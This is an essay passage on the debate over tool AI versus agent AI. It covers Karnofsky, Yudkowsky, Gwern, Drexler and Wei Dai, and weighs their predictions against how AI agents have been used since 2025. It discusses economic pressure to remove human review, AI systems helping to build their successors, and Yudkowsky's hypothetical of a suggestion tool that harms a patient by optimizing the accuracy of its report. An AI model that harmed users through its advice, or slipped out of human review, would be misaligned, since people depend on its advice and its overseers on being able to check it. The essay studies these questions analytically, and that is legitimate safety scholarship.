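These positions leave open whether a system can rewrite itself. Suppose Searle follows an instruction in his book to cross out rule 12 and copy in a new rule from one of the boxes. From then on, the room answers some questions differently. Its program has made a lasting change to its own instructions, whether or not anything in the room understands Chinese. An observer could confirm this just by comparing the book before and after. A system could also understand without being able to rewrite itself, as people understand Chinese but can't edit the connections in their brains.

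### Karnofsky's case for tools

Sterrett, in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, mentions hopes that Watson could go from competing with people to collaborating with them. Watson for Oncology had roughly this role, since it marked treatments in three colors and left the choice to a doctor.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that far more capable systems could work this way too. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which compares two kinds of program. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A *tool* then displays that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an *agent* carries out the action.

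Karnofsky's main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the driver the best one. He wrote that Watson was in "agent mode" on *Jeopardy!*, but that IBM could as easily have had it list its top answers with their scores. With the invented numbers from the Chile example, a tool would display Argentina at 0.78 and Bolivia at 0.32, while an agent would press the buzzer. Programmers can leave out the action as long as they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky expected that even artificial general intelligence could run as a tool, and thought this would be much safer because people could examine its reasoning before anything happened.

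He did not accept that a self-improving system must become an agent. He argued that developers could put a tool through an improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and leaves them with a better tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine later ran for 80 rounds and stopped, much as he described, although the product was an agent that edits files and runs commands. One commenter suggested a tool that proposes new code for itself and waits for people to install it. By the strict definition, this would not be self-modification, because a person would start each change.

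Karnofsky also considered whether a tool would need to act to collect data. He proposed giving it a fixed data set and perhaps a few approved ways to get more, such as searching Google. Once experience had shown that the tool worked as intended, people could remove steps of human review one at a time. A language model that can only write search queries fits this description well. But a developer who keeps removing steps will eventually have an agent, and Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents does not determine where to stop.

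### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to ask for in English but hard to specify in a program. Suppose a tool scores its reports by how accurately the user ends up predicting the future. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and near. If the patient loses hope and dies, the report was accurate and the patient spent nothing on treatment, but the tool has done harm just by displaying text.

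Human review may not catch such problems, because people often can't check the reasons for a suggestion. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended moving a pawn, for example, would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Watson's suggestions were easier to check, since a person could read the passages that supported them.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a very capable planner could do without writing programs. People worked on Rubik's Cube for about 30 years before they had a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. They did not modify themselves to find it, but they had to invent new algorithms and run them on computers. A planner that improved on their solution would presumably also need to do original research and write code. Forbidding it to edit its own code would remove only one source of danger.

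He also disputed the claim that software normally works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars correct skids without first getting a person's approval. Programs that make suggestions are more noticeable because people have to read the suggestions.

### Gwern on the pressure to build agents

The independent writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents even if tools are safer. One reason is speed. If a person's approval takes up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and the software's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

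speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

If human approval takes half the time in a process, making the software ten times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement to the software can more than double the speed of the process. The better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. In high-frequency trading, a firm that kept many people in the process could not compete.

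Human review can also lose its value. In a form of chess where people team up with computers, people at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, more and more wins came from exploiting the human opponent's mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

His other reason is that acting makes a system better at answering. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to calculate and what to look up will learn more from the same effort than one that uses whatever it is given. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a player that makes no moves learns nothing about the rules.

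Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to just give an answer. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act, and it covers only performance. An agent as accurate as a tool may still cost more to build and do more damage when it is wrong. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

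### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agrees that AI could come to improve AI very quickly, but he sees no need for a self-modifying agent to do it. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing, training and testing a component, and developers can automate these tasks one by one. The technology as a whole would then improve itself without any single program doing so. He calls the result comprehensive AI services. Some of the services would be agents, but they would be stable products with limited jobs.

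A program able to redesign itself would first have to be good at designing AI systems. Its developers could use that skill in their ordinary research as soon as the program had it, and still inspect and test each part. Drexler therefore finds the practical incentive to put the whole process inside one self-modifying agent surprisingly weak. He admits that the same skill would make such an agent easier to build for anyone who wanted one.

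He also argues that a bounded task limits what a system does. A program that must deliver a bridge design on time and within a budget gains nothing by acquiring unlimited resources. A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares this with how people build spacecraft. Separate teams propose plans, choose among them, carry them out and check the results, and no single person controls everything. The essay notes that developers usually train a model and then freeze it, so that it "performs without modifying itself".

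Gwern and Drexler disagree less than they seem to, because they use "agent" differently. A program that fixes a reported bug by editing files and running tests is an agent to Gwern because it acts, but a bounded service to Drexler because it has one job and stops when the job is done.

### Agents in use since 2025

Developers now let general models work for hours at a time, searching and writing and running code. METR's measurements show that the length of the tasks such systems can complete has grown quickly. This is evidence that the systems are getting better at keeping a goal and choosing subtasks, but because METR supplies each task, the measurements don't show whether they start work unasked or revise their goals.

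OpenAI and Anthropic also report that people oversee the AI used in their own research. People set the priorities for OpenAI's agents and often have to step in during longer tasks, and Anthropic's staff supervise the work that Claude "leads".

This record fits Gwern's prediction best, at least for programming. A model that only suggested code would have required people to copy it, run it and report the errors, and developers chose to automate those steps. His formula also helps explain why AI has raised coding activity much more than software releases, since people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. People remain involved partly because the agents still fail often, so it is too early to tell whether companies would keep people involved once failures became rare.

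Karnofsky's forecast that advanced AI would mostly run as a tool has not held up well. Developers can still build tools, as he claimed, since the same frozen model that edits files in one product can answer questions in another with no ability to act.

The evidence for Drexler's view is mixed. Models stay frozen while people use them, tasks have limits, and training is separate from the finished product, all as he described. But he expected specialized components to handle most tasks, and many companies now use one general model for jobs that IBM would have given to separate versions of Watson. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* replies that the best results increasingly come from systems with several components. This fits what has happened, since a general model can serve as several of those components, but it makes the prediction harder to test.

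Yudkowsky was right that much software acts without human approval. His more serious worry was that a very capable system could do harm through its advice alone. Figures on how long agents can work do not test this. To test it, researchers would have to study how people respond to advice they cannot check.

### Progress that outlasts the system

In an online discussion of whether Watson was narrow, one participant hoped it might become an example of a system that was smarter than people but harmless, because it could not improve itself. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and the long-term risks of AI, replied in 2013 that the technology behind such a Watson would inevitably help people build systems that could improve themselves. *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, an earlier post by Dai, argues more generally that any advance that brings a dangerous system closer, without helping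 to make it safe, leaves less time to solve the problem. Dai therefore rejects the common view among researchers that their work is safe because it has no chance of producing such a system by itself.

A system that cannot rewrite itself can still help produce new versions or other systems. Watson is weak evidence for this, because later answering systems replaced most of its components with a language model. Frozen language models are much better evidence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model that cannot change its own weights writes the code edits, and Claude writes most of the new code at Anthropic, which is building its successors.

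Dai's argument is hard to act on, however. A commenter asked which kinds of research it covered, and whether they included speech recognition or self-driving cars. Dai conceded that he saw no natural place to draw the line, since the same reasoning applies to faster computer chips, and that he was not sure what to do about it.
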